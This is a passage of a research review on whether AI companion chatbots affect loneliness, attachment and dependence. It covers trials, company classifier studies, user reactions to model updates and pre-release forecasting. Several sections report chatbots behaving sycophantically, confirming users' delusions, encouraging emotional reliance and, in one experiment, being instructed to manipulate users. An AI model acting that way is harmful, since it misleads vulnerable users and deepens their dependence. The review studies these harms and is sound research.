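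| Participants | 981 completed, of 2,539 enrolled | 183 | 1,820 completed, of 2,028 enrolled |
| Main outcomes | Loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence, problematic use | Loneliness, social health, perceived effect on relationships | Mood, attachment, emotional health, social health |

The MIT and OpenAI trial lost 61% of the people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, wrote too little or returned surveys late. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but heavy losses can undo this if different kinds of people leave each group. Kirk and colleagues lost only 10%, and the losses did not differ between their groups.

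### Voice, text and topic

Fang and colleagues created their two voices with short instructions to the model. The engaging voice was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and the neutral one "formal, composed, and efficient". Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4, their contact with family and friends from 0 to 5, and their emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. Problematic use meant compulsive use that disrupted sleep, work or other activities.

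In March 2025 the team reported that people who used either voice mode ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. They also reported that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. News outlets covered the trial widely. In the revised version of October 2025, however, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of any assigned condition.

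One possible reason is that the main regression in the March tables appears to have counted each of the 981 participants five times, as if each of their five surveys came from a different person. This would make the results look more than twice as precise as they were. Neither voice nor topic had a significant effect in the same version's weekly analysis, which allowed for repeated answers from one person. In that analysis, the engaging voice changed loneliness by −0.02 points compared with text (95% interval roughly −0.06 to 0.02) and dependence by −0.05 points (roughly −0.11 to 0.01).

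The March analysis also compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, although the assigned condition affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for someone using the engaging voice but more than most people spent with text, so the comparison matched typical voice users with unusually keen text users. Adjusting for time can create a difference between conditions that random assignment had ruled out.

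### Assigned condition and chosen amount of use

The finding that remained after the revision is that participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. Participants had to talk to it for five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. In the weekly analysis from March, people one standard deviation above the average in daily use scored about 0.03 points higher on loneliness, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.05.

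This is a correlation, and the trial's randomisation does not make it causal. Talking to a chatbot for longer may make people lonelier, but people may also talk to it for longer because they are already lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this solves only part of the problem. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and use the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

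Researchers have to assign the amount of use to find out what effect it has. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) describes a trial that did this by asking people to stop using AI. The 306 people who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the 319 who stopped for one day (β = −0.099, p = 0.028), and they interacted more with other people. This is stronger evidence that use can affect loneliness than the correlation is. But the participants gave up all AI, including tools for work and entertainment, so the result does not isolate the effect of emotional conversations. They also knew which group they were in, and some may have made a special effort to see friends during the two weeks.

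### A companion chatbot or word games

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample during the month. The trial had no control group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT, the holidays or the season was responsible.

Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem by giving their control group text-based word games for the same ten minutes a day. They measured loneliness with a 20-item questionnaire and social health with 18 items on topics such as belonging to a community. After three weeks, Replika had made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or people's relationships.

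The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If its 183 participants were split evenly, a simple comparison of the groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Repeated surveys make smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but the trial could still easily miss effects the size of those in the larger trials.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that the Replika users who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives. The measure of that effect ignored direction, so a person who thought Replika had greatly helped their friendships scored the same as one who thought it had greatly harmed them. The researchers did not manipulate participants' desire for company or how humanlike they found the chatbot, so these associations, like the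 one for heavy use, may have other causes.

The word games were more habit-forming than Replika when the researchers checked, four weeks after the trial, who was still using what they had been given, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for most people who try one, but these participants had joined a paid study and had not sought out a companion.

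### How a steering vector changes a model

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary the degree of what they called relationship-seeking in a chatbot's behaviour, as a drug trial varies a dose. Relationship-seeking included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of personal investment in the user.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running. If A is the activations and v is the vector, the next layer receives

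A + λv

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative λ pushes it away, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

To find the vector v, the team collected thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. It then trained v so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In the trial, the team set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that participants noticed the difference and that the model remained coherent.

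Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models relying on instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, so participants in the trial could not easily change their assigned condition by asking for a different style.

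The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its effects may still come partly from sycophancy.

### Mood, attachment and health

The main analysis compared the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The differences below are in points out of 100, except the last two, which are in standard deviations (SD).

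| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.71 | p = 0.042 |
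| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | p = 0.040 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | 0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Kirk and colleagues measured mood only among people assigned to emotional topics, immediately before and after each conversation. The gain of 2.53 points was small, and mood after conversations with the relationship-seeking model declined over the month.

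The measure of emotional health combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the measure of social health combined loneliness and contact with other people. The intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect of relationship-seeking unlikely. But both groups talked to a chatbot, so comparing them would not reveal any benefit or harm shared by the two kinds of model. Serious harm to a few people could also leave the average almost unchanged.

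Participants grew more attached over the month but enjoyed the conversations less. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking model 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the model was. Much of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect the end of the study as well as deepening attachment.

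The researchers looked for a sign of attachment that did not depend on self-report. At the end of the trial, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. On average, the relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study in which people had used the model only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

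Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", because their sadness at parting grew while their liking for the model fell. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend and is not a clinical measure of dependence. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly could be classed this way without having any trouble in their life.

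Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5 and weaker at λ = 1, perhaps because excessive warmth put people off. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to base cheap automated tests on experiments like this one. The result suggests that tests that only count relationship-seeking remarks would rank models wrongly, because people grew less attached to the most effusive model than to a more moderate one. The team estimates that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

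People assigned to emotional topics relied on the model more than those assigned to political ones, by 8.61 points (6.35 to 10.87), and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). Emotional conversations did not necessarily harm them, since people who discussed emotions were no worse off than those who had used the model once, while people who discussed politics were slightly better off. But this comparison with one-time users is weak evidence, because it was not randomised either and the interval printed for the political group does not fit its estimate.

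### Why the results appear to conflict

Headlines about these trials can suggest that chatbots relieve loneliness, increase it or make no difference. Much of this conflict arises because the trials make different comparisons. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a paper on a one-week study, reports that people felt less lonely after a session with a chatbot than before it. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. A chatbot can therefore relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later. This is consistent with the steering trial, in which mood improved briefly but health scores did not change.

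The trials also used different measures of attachment. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot grew distant, or could not bear to lose it. The average score after one week was 1.45 out of 5, which left little room to detect milder feelings. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people were sad that the week's conversations had finished. Someone can feel that way after a pleasant month without being dependent.

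The trials also differed in how strongly their conditions contrasted. Kirk and colleagues pushed one model in opposite directions along a single scale. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the text version of ChatGPT gave empathetic replies slightly more often than the engaging voice version (47% of messages against 43%), so comparing them did not test a warm chatbot against a cold one. That trial also had only about 330 people per topic type, too few to reliably detect a difference as small as the 0.06 SD that Kirk and colleagues found.

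Few participants resembled the people who cause the most concern. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant spent little more than the required five minutes a day with ChatGPT. In the steering trial, 4% used AI daily for company or emotional support before the trial began. At that rate, a trial of 2,000 people includes only about 80 such users, spread across five versions of the model. Data from ordinary use is needed to determine whether the other participants' results apply to them.

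## Studies of emotional reliance among actual users

The companies that run chatbots have records of the heavy, emotional use that the trials mostly missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have analysed millions of these conversations with automatic classifiers, language models that label text according to written instructions. Outside researchers cannot see the records, so they work from surveys, public posts and court documents.

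### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

The trial by MIT and OpenAI had a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for affective use, the use of a chatbot for emotional purposes such as support, comfort or company.

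Five broad classifiers first checked each conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and concerns about self-esteem. If any of them found something, narrower classifiers looked for particular behaviour, such as the user seeking comfort or preferring the chatbot to people, or ChatGPT calling the user a pet name like "honey".

To protect privacy, nobody at OpenAI read the conversations. The system kept only the labels, attached to an internal user number, which let the researchers follow one person over time and match the labels to survey answers. This also meant the researchers could not read a flagged conversation to see whether its label was right. They had checked the classifiers only on a small set of internal examples.

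The study compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. "Power users" had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and control users were a random sample of the feature's users. In November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 control users answered a pop-up survey. A minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English and found that, for most classifiers, the typical user still triggered the label in less than 1% of conversations or never. Only the top tenth of users triggered labels often, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

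The 6,000 were already among the heaviest users of voice, and the researchers ranked them separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for affection may be different people from the top tenth for loneliness. The finding therefore does not mean that a tenth of ChatGPT's users rely on it emotionally, but the concentration suggests that average results, including those of the trials, could hide harm to a small group.

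The classifiers agreed to some extent with what people said about themselves. Among about 400 people with both kinds of data, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations. Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over time. Most showed little change or became less emotional in their use, while a small group became more emotional. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

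### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for all of ChatGPT. The table converts them into numbers of people using the figure of 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the same month. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Claude conversations, cites the same figure.

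| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The figures cover a single week, and the yearly total would be higher unless the same people appeared every week.

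The numbers are uncertain because even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Two error rates matter: recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and the false alarm rate, the share of all other users that it flags by mistake. If F is the share of users flagged, r is recall and a is the false alarm rate, the true share is

p = (F − a) ÷ (r − a).

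Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users. If it finds half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, the true share is 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. If it finds 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, the true share is about 0.06%, or 445,000 people. These error rates are hypothetical, but even a 0.1% false alarm rate could account for most of the people flagged.

OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to find enough real cases. It did not publish the rate of false alarms or missed cases with its estimates, so readers cannot correct the figures or put a range around them. The figures are best treated as rough orders of magnitude, and they are more than a year old.

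The figures are useful mainly as a measure of how many vulnerable people a bad reply could reach. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons. OpenAI also estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced undesired replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. It did not report whether fewer people then showed signs of attachment, which would have come closer to measuring the harm.

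### Support and dependence in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has studied conversations with its chatbot using Clio, a tool that groups and summarises them without showing them to the analysts. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were affective. Most of these involved coaching or advice about relationships. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

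A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people, because someone who has hundreds of conversations about work may have only one about a divorce. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Anthropic did not link conversations to individual users, so it could not say how many people sought support or whether a few people accounted for most of those conversations. It acknowledges that this makes emotional dependence hard to study.

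Anthropic also compared the first and last three messages that people wrote in supportive conversations, and found that their tone became slightly more positive. The company was reassured that it saw no clear negative spiral. But people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, so their tone can improve even if they feel no better. People may also end a harmful conversation cheerfully, for example if they are delighted that a chatbot has confirmed a delusion.

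Sharma and colleagues looked for that kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They defined disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that are not one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they rated that potential as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

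Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider the last two figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

They also rated attachment, reliance and vulnerability, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. A user with severe attachment might write "I don't know who I am without you". Each of the three was severe in more than one in 10,000 conversations, and vulnerability was severe in about one in 300. Conversations with stronger signs of attachment or reliance generally had more potential for disempowerment.

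People with at least moderate attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Among people with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter had no functioning support from others. Most had some support and used Claude to fill the gaps. A developer that looked only for completely isolated users would therefore miss most people who relied on Claude heavily.

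The classifier's ratings also contain errors. In a test, more than 95% of them fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. But an error of one level can rate a moderate case as severe, and the headline rates depend on that distinction. A first filter, which removed irrelevant conversations, also discarded about a tenth of the relevant ones.

A company that monitored only users' ratings could mistake flattery for good service. When people gave Claude a thumbs up or down, they rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs that people had made value judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, which they often said they regretted.

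In user-rated conversations, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise continued over several months. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, but they could not determine which explanation was right.

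### When a companion changes

A chatbot update gives researchers a rare chance to study users' attachment without running an experiment. The company changes the chatbot for many people at once, whatever their mood or circumstances, so a sudden shift in how they feel is more likely to come from the update.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such updates, as Boles describes. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companion chatbot without warning. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than its predecessor. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.

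| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes similar reactions in interviews with 25 Replika users in Norway. Updates and technical faults had damaged their trust in the chatbot, and some grieved and gave up the relationship.

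The Reddit figures measure shares of posts, not the proportion of users who grieved. Contented users may have had little reason to post, and people who post in a forum about a chatbot are probably unusually attached to it. Using a word such as "depressed" also doesn't establish that someone was clinically depressed. Still, the timing is good evidence that the updates upset some people, and the larger change on the Replika forum is consistent with Replika being sold as a source of intimacy.

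De Freitas thinks that attachment to AI can make people more resilient and is not harmful in itself, but he sees a danger in how it exposes users to a company's decisions. This danger is difficult to evaluate before release. A less flattering model would do better on a sycophancy test, but the test would not include people who were attached to the model it replaced.

### The dispute over attachment and addiction

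Researchers disagree about whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction in the psychological sense. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led a review of 12 studies. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the studies had not demonstrated true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

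In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. A frequent habit is an addiction only if the person loses control over it, neglects other parts of life for it, or continues it despite real harm. By these standards, someone who talks to a chatbot every night for reassurance is not necessarily attached or addicted.

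The evidence from actual users meets some of these conditions. The reactions to Replika's update look like distress at separation, and many users turn to Claude when distressed. But nobody has shown that the same people also use a chatbot as a secure base, and a Reddit post or a single conversation is poor evidence for a pattern that develops over months.

The review has its own weaknesses. The original search records did not survive, so the team had to reconstruct its selection of studies, and it describes the final set as incomplete. The review covered work from 2010 to 2025, some of it on robots or older, scripted chatbots. It concludes that chatbot addiction remains unproven, which is different from finding that chatbots are not addictive.

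Other researchers think the signs already justify concern. Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, argue that chatbots encourage addiction by granting almost any request so easily, and that design may be partly to blame, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that users described failed attempts to quit and chatbots dominating their thoughts, both established signs of behavioural addiction.

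The clinical researchers Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a potential behavioural addiction that could, in rare cases, contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, covers a paper that links extensive use to psychological harm and suicide. Individual case reports can justify precautions but cannot establish how common such harm is.

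Impram and Szabo ask whether research has established a disorder, while Shen and colleagues describe people who say they can't stop. They disagree less than their language suggests. Both can be right, because posts from people who struggle to quit show that the problem exists but not how many users have it.

Severe dependence could also be rare and still affect many people. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% of whom used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of these students also sought help elsewhere, which suggests that chatbots do not generally replace other help. But about two-thirds of them still wanted more support, and the survey provides little evidence about teenagers who use a chatbot mainly for company.

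For a developer, whether a user meets the criteria for addiction may matter less than whether the user is harmed, for example by giving up sleep or friends for a chatbot. Definitions matter more when researchers compare rates, because those who count any fondness for a chatbot as attachment will report far more of it than those who require all four functions.

### What observation cannot settle

#### Whether use causes distress

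Differences in how people choose to use a chatbot can look like effects of the product. Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional cues were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when a trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice did not clearly lead users to show more emotion. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

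The same problem affects studies of loneliness. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Social Junk Food* (2026), a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford found that the companion chatbot users who confided the most had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The post presents this as evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people worse off. But unhappiness and isolation could also lead people to confide more in chatbots.

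Following the same people over time lets researchers see which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier, so loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, and an outside event could still explain both changes.

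#### What happens away from the chatbot

A company's records contain little beyond what people typed or said to its chatbot. They do not show whether someone called a friend afterwards, stopped going to work or began talking to a competitor's chatbot. A troubled user who disappears from the data may have recovered, lost interest or come to serious harm. Anthropic's two studies examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from one day to the next. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and analysis across several conversations, which would fill some of these gaps.

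#### Results that only the company can check

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions for their classifiers, so outsiders can run the classifiers on other conversations, but not on the original data to check the reported rates. The companies also decide what counts as dependence, which weeks to examine and whether to publish the results. Readers therefore have to take the figures largely on trust, although this is not evidence that the figures are wrong.

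Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to work around the lack of access by studying court documents from cases of alleged harm (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). The documents describe how relationships with chatbots developed and how some ended in serious incidents. These cases may reveal warning signs, but they leave out people who showed the same signs and came to no harm, so researchers cannot use them to tell how well a sign predicts danger.

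The team is also exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which developers could eventually use to test a system before release. Simulated users often react differently from real ones, so the researchers would need real conversations to check whether simulated attachment develops the way human attachment does.

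## How well controlled studies predict harm after release

A controlled study has ecological validity if its result also holds when people use the product in their own lives. Even a carefully run study can lack it. Wallach and colleagues treat validity as specific to a context and a population, so evaluators have to check it again when either changes. One check is predictive validity, which for a safety study means whether its measurements forecast the outcomes that matter after release.

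### How studies differ from ordinary use

Chatbot trials usually pay people to take part. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received $100 and a specially created ChatGPT account, and Phang and colleagues report that most aimed for little more than the required daily use. People who seek out a chatbot for company have a motive that these participants lacked, so a paid sample probably understates how dependent they become and may also understate how much they benefit. Payment also has an effect in the opposite direction, because it keeps people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

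Researchers often choose the task too. Among the heaviest tenth of users in that trial, the most common of the nine conditions was the engaging voice with no set topic. Set topics may therefore have reduced the kind of use that causes most concern, although that tenth contained only about 98 people. Persuasion experiments are more likely to overestimate real-world effects, because every participant has to hear the chatbot's case, while most people at home would never start the conversation.

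Small details of a task can also matter. In Chang and colleagues' ChatBench study, GPT-4o led Llama by 9 points among people who consulted the model immediately, but by only 5 points among people asked to try each question alone first.

Trials last weeks, but people may use a chatbot for years, so short trials understate harm that builds slowly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two users who reportedly died by suicide after weeks or months of intensive conversations with companion chatbots, though such reports cannot establish what caused the deaths. Short trials can also overstate effects that fade. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites mental health chatbots such as Woebot, which reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but systematic reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of meaningful benefit at longer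 follow-up.

A commercial chatbot also changes while people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.1 from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and with GPT-5.2 from 11 December. A 28-day trial that began with the GPT-5.1 sample would have ended two days before the GPT-5.2 sample began. Updates can make a chatbot safer or more harmful, so a trial could overstate or understate later harm. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation. The effect of memory is easier to reason about, because a chatbot that has stored a year of someone's confidences could be harder to give up than one that has stored a month of them.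 In that case, a trial would understate attachment even with memory switched on.

Researchers may also exclude the people at greatest risk, usually for good ethical reasons. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's own biases strengthen a false belief, deepen the person's bond with the chatbot and increase their isolation. If harm develops this way, a trial of people who are not vulnerable may show no harm at all, rather than a milder form of it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) argues for using simulated users in such cases because they allow tests that would be unethical or infeasible with real people. These tests help only to the extent that simulated users react like vulnerable people, which is doubtful.

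### Why trials miss rare harm

Even a perfectly realistic trial can be too small. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania can serve as an illustration. Suppose that each participant independently has a 0.07% chance of showing such signs and that the researchers detect every case. The chance that a trial of n people contains no cases is

(1 − 0.0007)ⁿ.

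A trial of 1,000 people would have 0.7 cases on average and about a 50% chance of having none. Researchers would need about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

One case would reveal little about the cause, because some people develop psychosis without using a chatbot. Researchers would have to compare randomly assigned groups. Suppose the rate is p₁ = 0.07% in one group and twice that, p₂ = 0.14%, in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

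n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

or about 33,600 people. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. Even a trial of that size would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If it lost participants at the same rate as the MIT and OpenAI trial, the researchers would have to enrol about 87,000 people per group.

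The weekly rate is only an illustration, because it counts possible signs from any cause. A longer trial would find more cases if different people showed signs each week. Detection errors make an increase harder to detect. If half of the 0.07% were false alarms, a doubling of real cases would raise the measured rate only to 0.105%, and detecting that rise would take about 112,000 people per group.

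As a rule of thumb, if none of the n people in a trial is harmed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate of harm is about 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 people the limit is 0.3%, which is 2.4 million people in a population of 800 million users. A developer that finds no serious harm in a large trial may therefore still be unable to rule out serious harm to a very large number of users.

### Forecasts for ChatGPT checked after release

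The most direct comparisons between a controlled test and later use cover what the chatbot wrote, but not what happened to its users. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in the new replies. After release, the team applied the same grading method to real conversations with the new model.

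They compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with conversations from the second and third weeks after launch. The table gives violations per 100,000 replies in the three categories most closely related to users' wellbeing.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
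| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have produced a slightly better forecast. The error on emotional reliance is the most serious, because the rate more than doubled when the forecast was for a decrease.

The simulation predicted rates better than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. Emotional reliance was one of the three exceptions. A developer cannot know before release which categories will change that much.

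The team also checked the older tests in OpenAI's system cards, which use prompts that have made previous models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The older tests predicted the direction of change in 7 of them, about what chance would give, while the simulation predicted it in 12. This comparison did not cover emotional reliance or delusions. Thirteen cases are few, but they give a reason to doubt that a better score on difficult prompts means better behaviour in ordinary use.

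OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median simulation error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. Differences between the test environment and the live product caused most of the large errors and mattered more than changes in what users asked. Engineers may be able to reduce these differences.

Outsiders can run a rougher version of this exercise. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated it with about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. This method can miss rare behaviours too. A test of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one example only if the behaviour occurs about three or more times per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate of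 reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia was not far above that.

The trial by MIT and OpenAI and its companion study of ChatGPT users come closer to comparing effects on people. In both, a small group accounted for much of the emotional use, and the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. But the two studies ran in parallel, so the trial's results were not a forecast, and both findings are correlations. Their results for voice also differed.

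### Persuasion and medicine

No published study appears to have measured the same persuasive effect both in an experiment and after release. In Google's manipulation experiments, talking to Gemini when it had instructions to manipulate raised the share of participants who changed sides on a policy by 18 percentage points, compared with reading cards. This result alone cannot predict the effect on a population, which also depends on how many people have such a conversation. If one person in 100 had one at home and the effect were the same, the share across the population would rise by only about 0.18 percentage points. Repeated conversations could increase the effect, and checking the claims or closing the window could reduce it.

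Medicine offers a better comparison. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE had matched or outperformed doctors in several consultations with trained actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Clinicians who did not know which plan came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but they found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

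The strong diagnostic results with actors therefore largely carried over to real patients, but under protective conditions. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a suitable computer, and it enrolled patients from about 10% of urgent care visits during the period. A doctor watched every conversation live and corrected errors afterwards. Nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but with 100 patients this is consistent with a true rate of such stops of up to 3%. The comparison with doctors was not fully independent, because the clinic sent them AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment.

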